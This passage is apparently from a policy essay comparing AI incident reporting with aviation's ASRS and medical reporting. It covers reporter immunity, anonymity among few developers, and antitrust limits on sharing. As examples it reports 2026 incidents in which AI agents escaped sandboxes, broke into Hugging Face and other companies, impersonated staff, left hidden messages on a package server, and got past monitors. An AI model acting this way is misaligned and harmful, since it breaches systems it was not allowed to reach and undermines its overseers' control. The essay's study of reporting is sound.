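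A bird strike is one of the easiest hazards to report because it is a physical event that often leaves a mark, and the pilot has no reason to feel ashamed of it. Hospitals miss about half of the harm to patients, even though many more people are there to see it. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which clinicians' reports uncovered new incidents most often, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found some that the clinicians had not found. An AI reporting system that took reports only from developers would lose similar additional reports, and probably more, because users and deployers see failures that developers can't.

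Of the industries Wei and Heim studied, pesticides may be the closest match to AI. Pesticides can harm the farm worker who sprays them or somebody who eats the crop much later, and no single group sees both kinds of harm. Reports reach the authorities through many channels, including poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most US states. Using many channels brings in more reports, but someone then has to notice when two concern the same event. ASRS analysts can match a pilot's report with a controller's by the place, time and kind of aircraft. Matching a wiki moderator's report with an OpenAI engineer's would require similar details, such as the exact times and web addresses of the posts.

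The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. AI would probably do better with Wei and Heim's alternative, a single system with different forms for different people, like MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines. A pilot knows to use the pilots' programme, but someone whose AI assistant has sent a private file to the wrong person can't be expected to know whether the model, the app or the settings caused it, and shouldn't have to find out before reporting it.

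### Whether witnesses need to share the danger

A reporting channel is of little use if the people who could use it have no reason to. Pilots can die in the crashes they fail to prevent, but AI engineers seldom suffer the harm their systems cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, it was Hugging Face that had to rebuild its defences. On this view, pilots have a motive to be candid that no rule can give AI engineers.

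Comparing aviation with medicine can't show how much shared danger affects reporting, because the two industries differ in so many ways. Doctors and nurses don't share their patients' danger, and hospitals miss much of the harm they do, which seems to support the idea that shared danger encourages reporting. But hospital staff also have trouble recognising harm and have reason to fear lawsuits.

Pilots send most of the reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which might be because they are at risk or because they see more. Controllers, dispatchers and mechanics also report, though they stay on the ground. By the time a pilot writes to ASRS, the flight is over and the report mainly protects whoever flies that route next, so fear of crashing is a rather weak reason to file one. Billings, who had read thousands of these reports, didn't think pilots wrote them to save their own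 lives.

A pilot who reports a confusing chart will probably use other charts that other pilots have reported, so pilots benefit from each other's reports. AI engineers benefit less when each works with a different company's models and tools, although the summer's sandbox escapes at several companies suggest that they have more in common than they might think.

Fear for their own lives is a weak motive for AI staff to report incidents, even though some would say they share the danger. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. If he is right, engineers are in danger along with everyone else. But an engineer who finds that a model has hidden a mistake in a summary can't easily connect it with their own survival, and one more report would reduce their risk by a tiny amount.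 Many of their colleagues don't expect a catastrophe. Some of those who are most afraid have resigned and spoken publicly, which may well be the right thing to do, but they can no longer see the traces.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned from the company. His worries were mostly about ordinary safety. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his explanation at length. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. He wants AI companies to make more use of people from such fields.

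Pilots share the danger of a failure, but a more important difference is that they learn early that a harmless slip is worth writing down, and they see the results in NASA's newsletter. AI companies could try to create the two motives Billings credited, a concern for safety and a belief that somebody will use the report, without putting anyone in danger. OpenAI's record in 2026 won't have encouraged that belief. The company let agents go on scanning its network in June, and employees who knew about the wiki saw that the company said nothing in public. They could reasonably conclude that a report changes little. Publishing cases promptly, with a note of what the company changed in response, would be an easy way to persuade them otherwise.

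### When somebody else may publish first

People also report because they expect the facts to become known anyway. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but reached no private data.

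Neely (2026), an Australian business adviser, writes in the essay *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory then redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the numerical address of the real site and went back to it twice. Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day, though no regulator required either to. Epoch also proposed that testing firms obtain consent beforehand, monitor tests as they run and report fully afterwards.

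Neely thinks "the certainty that the other party would publish" kept both organisations honest. This is plausible for Trajectory, because Epoch was free to describe the attacks on its own website, and if Trajectory had said nothing, Epoch's account would have stood alone. But Neely infers the motive from the outcome, and he concedes that both organisations had reputations to protect and that two reports are little evidence.

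His explanation, fear of exposure, only accounts for why an organisation admits what others can already see. Trajectory also wrote that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave, which Epoch could hardly have learned from its server logs. Similarly, many ASRS reporters write pages that they don't need for immunity.

Pilots reported altitude errors for the same reason once air traffic control detected them automatically. People can be prompted to report because they expect to be found out, but how much others learn from a report depends on how candid the reporter is.

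OpenAI went through a slower version of this in 2026. It acknowledged several incidents only after outsiders had made them public, and it promised its disclosure framework the day after the Nightingale Collective published its report on the wiki. Researchers who search public records can keep up that pressure, but only on failures that leave evidence outside the company. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) recounts a late-September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors or guardrails. Many of these presumably came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and most are not known to have done any tangible harm. Most are also secret. When a near miss happens inside a developer's own network, nobody is in Epoch's position to publish a second account, so outsiders hear of it only if an employee is willing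 to report it and the company is willing to pass it on.

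## What protection can be promised to those who report

An engineer who reports a model's misbehaviour, or their own part in it, can't be sure what will follow. A pilot can look it up. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Limited immunity goes further, and its terms are in an advisory circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

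- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- In the five years before the event, the person had no violation on record from an earlier FAA enforcement action.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

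### Why the FAA can make this promise

Pilots need immunity as well as confidentiality because the FAA usually has other information about an event, as the pilots' magazine Air Facts Journal points out. NASA doesn't tell the FAA who sent a report unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and immunity covers neither. If radar had recorded Accascina's flight through the corner of controlled airspace and the FAA had traced the aircraft to him, it could have opened a case without his report. He could then have produced the strip that NASA stamped and returned, and the FAA would have recorded a violation without punishing him. That finding would have prevented him from using the waiver again for five years, though he could still have sent NASA as many reports as he liked.

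The word "inadvertent" is narrower than it sounds. According to the helicopter magazine Rotor & Wing International, courts and regulators long took its standard meaning from *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 appeal by an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport. The court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone whose cup falls after they put it on the edge of a table has not, because they chose to put it there, even if they never wanted it to fall.

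The bargain works because the same agency, the FAA, issues the certificate, writes the rule, threatens the penalty and can decide not to impose it. The FAA also gives up little by waiving the penalty, because it regards a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude" that makes future violations less likely. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver, although Billings doubted that this was their main reason.

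The FAA can make promises only for itself, so its circular doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot or a passenger from suing. Airlines deal with part of this problem through a separate programme, ASAP, in which a committee from the FAA, the employer and the union reviews each employee's report. If all three agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action and the committee works out a correction, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains. If the committee rejects it, the reporter may face FAA enforcement. The employer's seat on the committee matters because only the employer can agree not to discipline its staff.

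### No licence to lose

In the United States and Europe, nobody needs a licence to train an AI model or build a product on one. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop agents that were scanning its research network. If a staff member had wanted to report that advice to an outside body as a mistake, no regulator could have offered them immunity, because none was threatening to punish them. They might have worried that OpenAI would dismiss them for revealing confidential information. OpenAI might have worried about lawsuits and losing customers.

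Some people who use AI hold professional licences. A medical board, for example, could promise leniency to a doctor who reports relying on a chatbot's advice about a dose. This would be worth doing, but it would cover a small share of AI use and hardly any of the people who build the models. Governments could also license AI engineers, but it would be odd to introduce the threat of losing a licence mainly so that regulators could waive it for those who report.

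There are also few rules to break. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 describe a provision that imposes or recommends a duty to report, and the rest record that there is none. Even where rules exist, the FAA's first condition would exclude much of what AI companies most need to hear about. By the court's reasoning, letting a suspicious run continue and restarting an evaluation after agents have escaped from it are purposeful choices, even though the people at OpenAI who made them did not want the agents to attack anyone.

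ASRS also protects individuals, whereas AI laws mostly place duties on companies. The FAA has separate schemes for companies. The *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers and holders of design approvals that discover their own apparent violations, and airlines have a similar scheme. The company must report the violation under its own name before the FAA finds out by other means, stop the violation, and carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. In return, the FAA forgoes the fine. A regulator that wanted AI developers to admit their failures would do better to copy this scheme than ASRS, because it would know which developer had the problem and could check that the developer fixed it.

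### Keeping reports out of court

Medicine shows that licences alone would not solve the problem. American states license doctors and nurses, so their boards could imitate the FAA. But a board can't waive a malpractice suit, because the claim belongs to the patient. Hospitals told staff to record only bare facts because of lawsuits.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a reporting privilege. If a hospital prepares a report for a patient safety organisation and sends it there, the patient's lawyers generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. A judge can release it for a criminal case, but only under strict conditions. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so the patient can still sue and prove what happened from other evidence. The act also forbids employers from punishing anyone for reporting in good faith.

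The privilege has not made hospitals good at reporting. The inspector general's study covered patients who left hospital 13 years after the law passed, and the hospitals still missed about half of the harm. Staff hadn't recognised much of that harm, which no legal protection could have changed. But the study suggests that removing the fear of lawsuits is not enough by itself.

A privilege may suit AI better than medicine in one respect, because an AI system's trace can record what it did in more detail than a medical record usually can. If the law protected an engineer's account of why something happened but left the traces available to courts, victims would lose relatively little evidence. Developers would have to preserve the traces, and the law would have to stop them from hiding ordinary records by sending them through the protected channel. Hospitals and patients have fought over which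 records are protected, and the supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida had to decide whether the federal privilege covered incident reports that state law already required.

The European Commission has offered AI developers much weaker protection. Its template for reporting serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm page act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report, which is what the lawyers are likely to worry about.

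### Protecting the reporter's job

A privilege would not help an engineer who mainly fears dismissal. Whistleblower laws offer some protection against that. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to reports of AI Act breaches, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act has no AI-specific whistleblower provision. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

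These laws protect people who accuse their employer of something serious, whereas ASRS collects reports of mistakes and near misses. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell outsiders about the agents on the German wiki would have had trouble showing a catastrophic risk, and it isn't clear which law the company had broken. An engineer who reported having misconfigured a sandbox would have an even weaker claim to protection. The laws may therefore give the least protection to the people whose near misses would be most useful to learn about.

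European aviation law gives reporters stronger protection. Under Regulation 376/2014, staff must report certain events and may voluntarily report others. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and member states may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. *AI for Safety Data Management*, a presentation by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), shows that reports in its member states doubled in eight years and links part of the increase to the regulation. The regulation also specified what people had to report, so nobody can tell from the total how much the protection contributed.

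AI laws could copy the rule on employers without requiring anyone to be licensed. A legislature would need to forbid retaliation for any good-faith report to a designated body, even if the reporter could not show that someone had broken a law. This would protect engineers from dismissal but would not make companies more willing to report.

### Separating reporting from liability

According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026) that the EU adopt two principles from aviation. The EU would separate the reporting of incidents from liability for them, and independent authorities would investigate. Ansari adds that when the same body operates, regulates and investigates, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

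The AI Act currently combines these functions. The European Commission lists accountability among the aims of Article 73, the act's reporting duty for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the authority that receives a report can order the product off the market. A provider that reports candidly therefore gives evidence to a body that can act against it. The FAA had the same difficulty with its own programme in 1975, although Article 73 at least makes reporting compulsory.

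*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites Regulation 376/2014 as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without the reporter being punished, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73. The aviation regulation does show this, but it mainly protects people, such as a pilot or mechanic who reports through an airline. Under Article 73 the reporter is the provider, the same company that might have to pay a fine or compensation. If the EU protected the provider in the same way, often nobody would be answerable, whereas an airline still is when its mechanic is protected.

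I think it follows that Chatzipanagiotis's two principles need different treatment.

Separating reports from liability can deprive victims of evidence, whereas having an investigator with no power to punish takes nothing away from them. The separation would be easier in Europe than in the United States because the AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, gives citizens no private right to sue under it. Regulators therefore control more of the legal threat to those who report, but victims can still sue under national law, and the EU's revised product liability rules will cover software from December 2026.

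### Fines that a regulator could waive

New penalties might seem to give AI regulators the bargaining power that the FAA has. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

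Whether a regulator can trade a fine for a report depends on what the fine is for. A developer that reports an incident on time has already avoided the penalty for failing to report, so it gains nothing from an offer to waive that penalty. California also penalises large developers that depart from their own published safety frameworks, and waiving that fine would have some value. A developer that admitted skipping a promised test, for example, could escape the fine by running it. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and the more a waiver matters to them, the more reason they have to promise little. The EU has more to offer, because its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to keep the models secure.

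Even so, a million dollars is a small threat to a large AI company, while a suspended certificate can stop a pilot from working. The fines also don't fall on the engineer who saw the failure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 IAPS proposal, suggests another incentive: developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. The scheme's operator would then hold money that developers want back, without having to find a violation first. The deposit would have to be large to matter, but in a voluntary scheme a large deposit would give companies a reason not to join.

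### Safe harbours and negligence

IAPS also proposes a safe harbour that protects companies from legal liability arising from taking part in reporting. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. But a careless company could report its failures and escape the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which a federal evaluator would test models before release but could not block them. It treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. If regulators can't stop a dangerous release, the prospect of paying for the damage may be the strongest remaining restraint on the company.

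Aviation's disclosure scheme for companies shows that the danger is real. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed to the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded the aircraft until they were inspected, but it kept flying them for several more days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The scheme's conditions should have prevented this, but the official responsible did not enforce them.

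The objection is strong against a safe harbour that cancels liability for the incident itself, but much weaker against one that follows the FAA's terms, which exclude accidents, crimes and incompetence and leave injured people free to sue. Under those terms, OpenAI could have reported the sandbox escapes in May and June without a penalty if it had stopped the runs and fixed the sandbox, but it would have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face. A legislature would probably have to relax the FAA's condition that violations be inadvertent, since so many AI failures follow from deliberate decisions. It could instead exclude serious disregard of an obvious risk, as the European aviation rules do. Restarting the evaluations in July might well have been unprotected even under this looser rule.

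The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system proposed in August 2026 for reporting AI security incidents, can't offer legal protection against lawsuits or dismissal. No law can stop customers from leaving a company that has admitted an embarrassing failure, so a company that fears losing business is safe only if readers of the published report can't work out whose failure it describes.

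## Hiding the source of a report when there are few developers

Removing names from a report hides its source only if the remaining details fit many people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population, as cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

ASRS analysts therefore make many details less specific. On the coding form in NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System Database Fields*, they record the month of an event but not the day, and the time only as one of four six-hour periods. They can enter "ZZZ" in place of an airport's code, and they write "air carrier" instead of naming the airline. Most reports identify small private aircraft only as high-wing or low-wing, according to General Aviation News (2019).

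A determined reader can undo some of the de-identification. NICAR's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System README* (2010), a guide for American journalists who use the data, mentions that some had used FAA databases, sources and news reports to identify ASRS events more precisely. Even after identifying an event, they would still have had to find out who reported it.

### How many facts it takes

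Suppose someone tries to identify the pilot who filed a report by learning yes-or-no facts about them. A fact that is true of half the remaining candidates cuts the list in half, so narrowing N people to one takes about log2(N) such facts. The FAA's *Active Pilots Summary* (2026) counts 899,601 pilots on June 1, including students, so the searcher needs about 20 facts.

Real facts rarely split a group evenly. The FAA counts 190,023 of these pilots with an airline transport certificate, the highest grade, and 2,548 of those have an address in Alaska. Knowing both facts about a pilot narrows the group more than halving it eight times would, but still leaves 2,548 people.

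An AI developer's staff have far fewer people to hide among. As an illustration, the table uses five developers that could have trained the model in a report and 50 people at each who would have known about an incident like this one.

| Who the searcher wants to find | Candidates | Yes-or-no facts needed, if well chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A US pilot | 899,601 | 20 |
| The developer | 5 | 3 at most |
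| An employee of a known developer | 50 | 6 at most |
| An employee when the developer is unknown | 250 | 8 at most |

The employer recognises its own incident, so it doesn't have to work out which developer the report came from. It needs only the six facts that separate one employee from the other 49. It is also the party the employee probably fears most.

### What an ordinary AI report gives away

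Suppose an engineer reports, without naming anyone, that in May, during the training of an unreleased model, agents used an internal server for software packages to leave one another messages.

The words "unreleased model" rule out nearly every user and deployer. If only two of the five developers released a major new model that summer, the month narrows the source to those two. If only one of them has said publicly that it trains agents to install software, the type of tool identifies the company. The engineer might also mention noticing the messages on a night shift, and a manager with the staff rota could then narrow 50 names to three or four.

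Regulators ask for details that could help identify a developer. In the reporting templates that Sidhu and colleagues compare, the European Commission asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, along with the product's identification numbers and software version. The OECD asks how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether it was interacting with other systems. A regulator needs to know whose system failed, but an organization that received reports and wanted to hide the developer's identity would have to remove much of this information before publishing them.

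If the receiver removes everything that might identify the company, the engineer's report becomes something like "an AI agent communicated in an unexpected way". That hides the source, but it is too vague for other developers to use. They needed to know about the package server, which OpenAI's agents later used to reach the internet.

Still, hiding the developer does not always destroy the lesson. The receiver could leave out the month and the fact that the model was unreleased, and other developers could still check their own package servers. Anthropic's case loses even less, since any developer can check its tests for fictional targets with real web addresses without knowing who made that mistake first. Hiding the developer does more damage to the lesson when a failure depends on how the model was trained. Readers then need to know about the training method to judge whether their own model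 might fail the same way, and specialists may recognise whose method it is.

Careless editing to protect confidentiality can make safety data much less useful. In the early 2000s, NASA surveyed airline pilots about safety events and promised them confidentiality, then released edited data after someone filed a freedom of information request. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) criticised the edited data. NASA had given only the year of each interview, so readers couldn't see whether bird strikes rose in summer or track what happened after a change in procedures. In the second release, it also put the answers about each type of event in a separate file and shuffled their order, so readers couldn't check whether one pilot had given implausible answers throughout. The council thought NASA could have published more totals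 without endangering anyone's confidentiality. NASA hadn't planned for the release and seems to have edited the data without considering how people would analyse it. An organisation that receives AI incident reports could avoid this by deciding what readers need before it removes anything.

### When software does the matching

Language models have made it cheaper to identify people from what they write. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI in research. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 of the interviews, at a cost of between $1 and $4 per person. They judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. They point out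 that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the main change is the price.

These scientists were probably easier to find than an AI engineer would be, because they had published papers about the work they described. There may be no public record of a near miss inside a developer. But an employer can compare a report's wording with its staff's internal messages, and it only has to choose among 50 people rather than search the whole internet. The receiver could rewrite the report to disguise the reporter's style, but this would lose the reporter's own words, which Billings thought were the most valuable part.

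### Why aircraft manufacturers don't break ASRS

ASRS works even though only a few companies make airliners, but this is weak evidence against the argument above because pilots send most of the reports. In the 2020 breakdown in Hooey's October 2021 slides, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, manufacturers' staff don't have their own category, and "other" accounts for only 0.3%.

ASRS can name an aircraft type without exposing the reporter because so many people fly and maintain each type. In 2021 its staff kept a watch list that included the 737 Max, which only Boeing makes. In another case, a pilot reported that the wings had oscillated after light turbulence at about 40,000 feet. The aircraft had after-market winglets, upturned wing tips that an owner adds after buying it. ASRS passed this on to the FAA, which needed to know about the winglets but not who the pilot was. The FAA replied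 that it had found some 40 similar incidents and that its certification staff had begun considering a response.

Manufacturers sometimes recognise their own products. After NASA printed a mechanic's report about fuel in the December 2024 issue of *CALLBACK*, the fuel's producer contacted ASRS to dispute it, saying the mechanic had probably used a different fuel. NASA added the producer's objection to the newsletter. This identified the company, if the original report hadn't already, but the mechanic stayed anonymous.

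Much like an airline crew, a business that uses an AI model can name the model and version in a report without revealing itself, if thousands of other businesses use the model too. A business with a very unusual use for the model is easier to identify. Ordinary users are harder to identify because there are more of them, but they shouldn't quote a conversation word for word, since a developer that stores conversations could search for the quoted text. The receiver of the report can paraphrase any quotes.

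The source of a report is hardest to hide when the reporter works at a frontier developer. The closest counterparts in aviation are engineers at Boeing or Airbus. ASRS receives very few reports from them, so its record is little evidence of whether staff at a handful of manufacturers could report in confidence. Staff at frontier developers are still worth including, because they see failures that nobody else can.

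### Small hospitals and rare specialties

Medicine has small groups as well. If a hospital has one anaesthetist on duty at night, colleagues will know who wrote about a problem with the anaesthetic at 3 a.m. An outside patient safety organisation can hide the hospital among thousands of others, but it can't hide the anaesthetist from those colleagues. In a rare specialty it may not even be able to hide the hospital. When only a few centres perform an operation, naming the operation nearly identifies the surgeon, and the patient's family may recognise the case too.

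A patient safety organisation can leave out a report about a rare operation, or call the operation "surgery", and still have plenty of falls and medication errors from ordinary wards to publish. A system for frontier AI developers has no such supply of ordinary cases, because nearly every report could reveal its source, as a report about a rare operation could.

Some small communities want confidential reporting anyway. CHIRP, Britain's counterpart to ASRS, accepted only 489 aviation reports in the year covered by its *Annual Aviation Report FY2023 24* (2024). It opened a channel for skydivers because British Skydiving asked for one, and was looking into another for the space sector. This shows demand for such channels, but it doesn't show that a skydiver's report can stay anonymous at a small club.

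### Ways to protect a source in a small group

The simplest remedy is to delay the report. After six months, all five developers may have released new models, and an undated report could describe any of them. But the warning may be useless by then. In 2026, only two weeks passed between the alert about agents scanning OpenAI's network and the break-in at Hugging Face. The employer will also still remember the incident after the delay.

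Pooling several developers' cases into one account hides each developer better, but the pool needs at least three developers. If there are only two, each can recognize its own case and work out which details belong to the other. In the summer of 2026 a receiver could have pooled three cases, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had a model break into somebody else's systems during testing. But a receiver might wait a long time for a third case of a new kind of failure, which is the kind other developers most need to hear about.

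The receiver could instead immediately publish only the lesson. In June it might have told every developer to check whether agents could reach the internet through a package server. This is the best remedy for urgent warnings, but readers have to trust that the receiver drew the right lesson. Hollnagel's industrial system, whose staff set the narratives aside, shows how easily the causes can get lost. Busy engineers may also ignore an instruction if they can't see what went wrong elsewhere. NASA avoids this in CALLBACK by printing excerpts from the reports. A receiver of AI reports could send out the lesson first and publish a fuller account later, once it has cases to pool.

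Even a well-edited report can reveal its source if the developers comment on it. When journalists ask whose failure it was, four of the five can truthfully deny that it was theirs, and the fifth's silence then exposes it. Pilots don't have this problem, because 899,600 of them would have to issue denials. The developers would have to agree in advance not to comment on any report, and keep to that agreement even when a rival is in trouble.

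The other option is to name the developer and protect only the person. ASRS does something similar with airports. In 2023 NASA sent a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International, and the airport replied that it would repaint, enlarge and move a painted X. The notice probably wouldn't have had that result if it hadn't identified the airport. Wei and Heim also find that most compulsory systems don't offer anonymity to companies that report. If the developer's name is public, the receiver can publish the month, the model and the tool, and other developers can judge whether they have the same problem. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, so this would probably need a law.

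That leaves the employee, who is one of 50. A developer could let more of its staff see the traces, so that more people might have written the report. But the number of facts needed to identify the reporter grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so ten times as many people would raise it only from six to nine. Removing three facts from the report is easier. These could be the reporter's job, their shift and how they noticed the problem, which other developers seldom need.

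The FAA may not seek information that might reveal who was involved in an ASRS report. A law could likewise forbid an AI developer to look for the employee who wrote an incident report. This would deter a formal search, but a manager could still recognise the reporter from the events described. A ban on retaliation protects the reporter from an employer better than any editing of the report can. The receiver could also show the reporter the edited text before publishing it, since the reporter knows which details only a few colleagues would recognise. To do this, the receiver would have to stay in contact with the reporter until publication, and so keep the reporter's name for longer than NASA does.

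## Sharing reports among competitors

A developer willing to be named in a report may still object to what rivals would learn from it. If OpenAI had warned other developers in early July 2026 how its agents took over Artifactory, its package server, it would also have revealed that it had a model good enough at hacking to find a previously unknown flaw. About 95% of the agents in that month's test ran an unreleased research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a page by the law firm Holland & Knight.

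A useful incident report can contain sensitive information. To explain why a model misbehaved, engineers may have to describe how they trained it. If they explain how they detected the problem, rivals learn what the company's safeguards can catch and can guess what they miss. A business that reports a failure in its product may have to reveal who its customers are and what they use the product for. Some of these details would also help attackers.

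### Whether airlines compete on safety

Airline executives often say that carriers don't compete on safety. Airlines have good reason to cooperate, because they share runways, controllers and types of aircraft, and a crash can put passengers off flying with any of them. Most of the hazards in this report's aviation examples also weren't specific to any one airline. If a United pilot reports that "cleared for the approach" is ambiguous, or that a taxiway marking is confusing, Delta learns about the phrase or the marking but nothing about United's fares, costs or plans.

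The saying fits aircraft manufacturers less well, since a report about a design flaw can reveal how a manufacturer builds its product. AI developers are more like manufacturers than like airlines in this respect. They also compete on safety, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its systems will pay for one that stays within the limits it is given.

Drug companies guard their methods as well, yet regulators require them to report serious side effects. Once a medicine is on sale, its active ingredient is public, so a report reveals little to rivals about what the company is developing. The same would often be true of a report about a released AI model. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to reports about unreleased models, which were involved in some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

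### How much of a report is really secret

The evidence that trade secrets stop AI companies from reporting is mostly indirect. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites research on companies in general that lists protecting proprietary information among the reasons they withhold bad news. Holland & Knight warns AI companies that cooperation could put trade secrets at risk. Neither source measures how many incident reports AI companies have withheld for this reason.

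Several of the summer's failures had causes as ordinary as a bad taxiway marking, and the developers could have warned others about those causes without describing their models or training. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report, so it can't have thought most of those details too valuable to release, at least once the attack was public.

Google's experience with its Gemini model is better evidence of what companies keep quiet. In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI systems, gave Gemini an exercise in hacking a fictional company. The test environment had internet access by mistake, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two other tests, it found credentials in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

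The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, after learning of the Hugging Face break-in. The breaches became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google confirmed them on September 18 and said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It had also made sure the three companies knew.

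Google said it had seen no need for a public announcement because Gemini had done no damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google also said that its safety checks had worked as intended and that Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company. Google didn't cite commercial secrecy, and may not have thought a near miss was worth announcing, though an ASRS analyst would have wanted a report of it.

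Other developers would have learned most from an explanation of why Gemini stopped. Claude Mythos 5 had faced a similar question and reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. If Gemini's restraint came from Google's training, the explanation would be valuable to Google's competitors, and Google would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. ETV Bharat was already comparing Gemini favourably with Claude, which gave Google a selling point that an airline would not get from a misread chart.

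### Competition law

American competition law forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that cooperation between AI labs can raise legal issues without being unlawful.

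Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns. The danger is that companies might also exchange information such as release dates or pricing plans, which could help them coordinate. But Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter a company, because even an investigation that clears it is expensive. The government added to this uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It began consulting on new ones in February 2026, but had issued no replacement when aicentral reviewed the matter some months later in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

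In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

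The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and offered to meet with any lab that had concerns. A predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The legal review that quotes them, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, compares incident reports to the technical warnings about cyber threats that the agencies approved in 2014. It considers discussions of model capabilities and release timing closer to a violation. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies can legally cooperate more than the argument over a waiver suggests.

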